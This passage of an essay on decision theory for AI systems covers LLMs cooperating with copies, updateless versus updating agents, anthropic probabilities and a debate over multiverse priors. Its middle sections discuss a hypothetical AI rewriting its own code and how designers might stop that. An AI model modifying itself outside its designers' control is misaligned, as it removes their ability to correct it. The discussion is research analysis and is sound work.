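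The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and seldom about the welfare of both players, so kindness towards a copy doesn't seem to explain much of the cooperation. But some of the cooperation may have little to do with decision theory, since three models cooperated even when told that the similarity score was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise.

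None of this shows whether a model is updateless. A player in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy observes nothing that would make updating change the choice, so EDT and UDT both recommend cooperating. DTBench has nearly the same limitation. Emery Cooper, one of Oesterheld's collaborators, sorted 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. On 13 of them, EDT with updating, updateless EDT and FDT all give the same answer. Only two distinguish EDT with updating from the other two theories, which is far too few to support a conclusion.

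There is even less evidence about anthropic problems. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that the major models answer 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty, but its author calls the test "simply an exploration". The models also only had to give a probability, which doesn't determine a choice. None of these tests measures how a model weighs numbers of observers when it acts. A more direct test could give a model Psy-Kosh's problem and check whether it still answers "nay" after learning that it is a decider.

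### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), by a group mostly at Google, gives a theoretical account of copied AI systems. It starts from AIXI, which has beliefs about its environment but treats its own policy as outside that environment. The paper's agents instead have beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent and its environment. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and its actions can be evidence about other agents.

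Suppose an agent is about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma from the Kimi experiment. It gives probability 0.4 to a universe where both players run a program that cooperates and 0.4 to one where both run a program that defects. It divides the remaining 0.2 equally among four universes in which the players are unrelated, one for each combination of choices. If the agent cooperates, the probability that the other player does too is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, and if it defects, that probability is 0.1. Cooperating is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and defecting is worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the agent cooperates.

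Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents' priors give some weight to the universe they are in, their predictions become accurate and their behaviour approaches a new kind of equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices.

A broad prior that meets this condition is hard to find, because an agent that can consider every computable universe is not itself computable, so none of those universes contains it. They solve this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. The resulting prior includes all computable universes and favours simple ones.

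They also prove that under a universal prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the same code can describe both. An agent that gives simpler universes more probability therefore expects others to resemble it to some degree, even without being told so.

This approach resembles UDT in that it places the agent inside the universes it considers and lets its choice bear on everything that runs similar code. But these agents update, so they would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. They also treat a choice as evidence, as EDT does, instead of working out its logical consequences. The theorems concern ideal agents that no computer could run. Language models do predict actions and observations together, so it is natural to compare them to these agents,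 but the comparison is only an analogy.

### Becoming updateless from now on

An agent that updates may not want to keep updating. Cole Wyeth illustrates this in *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* with a game in which Omega offers $10 if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays $1,000, but only to an agent that would have left the $10 on tails. Before the toss, leaving the $10 has an expected value of $500, and taking it has an expected value of $5. An agent that updates would take the $10 after seeing tails. If it expects the game and can rewrite its own code, it gains by removing that tendency before the toss.

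Like other arguments from commitment, this one applies only to what the agent has not yet learned. Wyeth therefore expects capable agents to become updateless about future observations but to keep acting on what they already know.

Supporters of UDT reply that if agents want to stop updating as soon as they can, designers should build them updateless from the start. *Updateless Decision Theory* adds that self-modification is risky, which is a reason to build agents that don't need it. Wyeth answers that the designers already know a great deal about which universe they are in. A UDT agent with a bare prior would sacrifice things the designers value for the sake of universes they know are not theirs. He thinks such agents would probably never become powerful, and that if one did, its designers would have failed to give it their goals. His prediction about power is a conjecture, since nobody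 has built such agents.

Keeping earlier knowledge partly solves the problem of improbable worlds. If an agent learns it is on Earth before it stops updating, it gives no weight to the possibility that it ended up in Lizard World, so the lizards can't stop it from eating apples. Strange worlds that it has not yet ruled out can still influence its choices.

Universes that contain the agent's duplicates are harder to remove, because the duplicates share its evidence. Take the crowded universe again, where 10¹² of 10²⁴ runs of the agent's decision procedure receive its evidence, and let the ordinary universe have a single run, which receives it too. The agent updates, stops updating, and then chooses whether to gain 100 in the ordinary universe at a cost of 1 for each instance in the crowded one. If it adds up gains and losses, the result depends on how it updated:

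| Rule the agent used before it stopped updating | Weight of the crowded universe | Ordinary universe contributes | Crowded universe contributes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out only universes where nobody has its evidence | 10⁻⁶ | +100 | −1,000,000 | Refrain |
| SSA, with every run in the reference class | 10⁻¹⁸ | +100 | −0.000001 | Act |
| SIA | 0.999999 | +0.0001 | about −10¹² | Refrain |

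Only SSA with a broad reference class solves this problem. SIA makes it far worse, because the agent counts the instances twice, once in its beliefs and again in its policy. Boltzmann brains and simulations with the agent's memories raise the same difficulty if they last long enough to have something at stake. An agent that updates first and becomes updateless later must therefore choose a rule for anthropic probabilities, a choice that UDT was supposed to make unnecessary.

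It also matters when an agent modifies itself. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* warns that an agent free to rewrite itself might do so at the moment of its creation, when it knows almost nothing, and would then have most of UDT's problems. A language model is probably better placed, because training exposes it to a great deal of information about the actual universe before it can reason about changing itself.

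Wyeth suggests that designers either prevent an AI from modifying itself until it knows roughly as much as they do, or build one that doesn't want to modify itself, perhaps because its prior makes it cautious or because it trusts only its designers to change its code. He recommends that people attracted to UDT apply it to a fairly recent set of beliefs, perhaps everything they know now. Dai's argument about the resolution one would have made at fifteen challenges any such starting point, but Wyeth's has the advantage of keeping what people have learned.

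### Would a very capable AI take every universe seriously?

How much of the worry remains also depends on whether a well-informed agent would still give weight to a multiverse containing every mathematical structure. Wyeth and Dai debated this in the 2025 discussion of *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*. Wyeth had written that such multiverses are tools for reasoning that people mistake for features of reality. Dai answered that the whole multiverse may be simpler than any one universe in it. A very short program can run every possible program a little at a time, but a program for a single universe has to specify which one.

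Wyeth objected that this doesn't simplify an explanation of what an observer sees, because the explanation must still include her location in the multiverse. He also thought it circular to call the multiverse simple because a short program generates it, since that measure of simplicity already assumes that reality is the output of a program. In his view, the universal prior's success at prediction is no reason to take its picture of reality literally. Dai replied that an infinite collection can be simpler than its members under any measure that doesn't penalise size, and that the observable universe already seems too large for such a penalty to be plausible.

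Dai also appealed to fine-tuning, the claim that life is possible only because the constants of physics fall within narrow ranges. If only one universe exists, constants within those ranges look like extraordinary luck. Wyeth doubted that physicists can tell which other values would rule out life, and suspected that a deeper theory might leave no constants free to vary.

Wyeth and Dai came closest to agreement on probabilities. Wyeth gave about a 33% chance that reality is something like a program running all programs, or a multiverse that favours simple universes. He gave close to 67%, the most his first estimate allowed, to the possibility that taking this idea seriously is a philosophical mistake that a superintelligence would recognise. Dai asked how a superintelligence could recognise it, since no observation seems able to rule the idea out and Wyeth had no outline of the required argument.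 Wyeth said the answer might depend on whether our universe is a typical computable one, and that the discussion had moved him slightly towards Dai's view.

Dai has the stronger position in this exchange on the narrow point that nobody has shown how to reduce the probability to a negligible level, since expecting a superintelligence to find the argument does not provide it.

Updating protects an agent less from the lizards' influence if the multiverse is real, because the lizards still exist elsewhere after the agent learns it is on Earth. In the earlier example, eating an apple gained 10 on Earth, and lizards with a weight of 1/1,000 withheld 100,000 from apple-eaters. Suppose the agent gives probability h to all these universes being real and, if they are, cares about each in proportion to its weight. Eating is then worth about 10 − 100h, so the agent eats only if h is below 10%. At Wyeth's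 33%, it would not eat the apple, however much it had updated. An agent that cares only about its own universe would eat the apple whatever h is, and Wyeth expects such agents to outcompete the rest.
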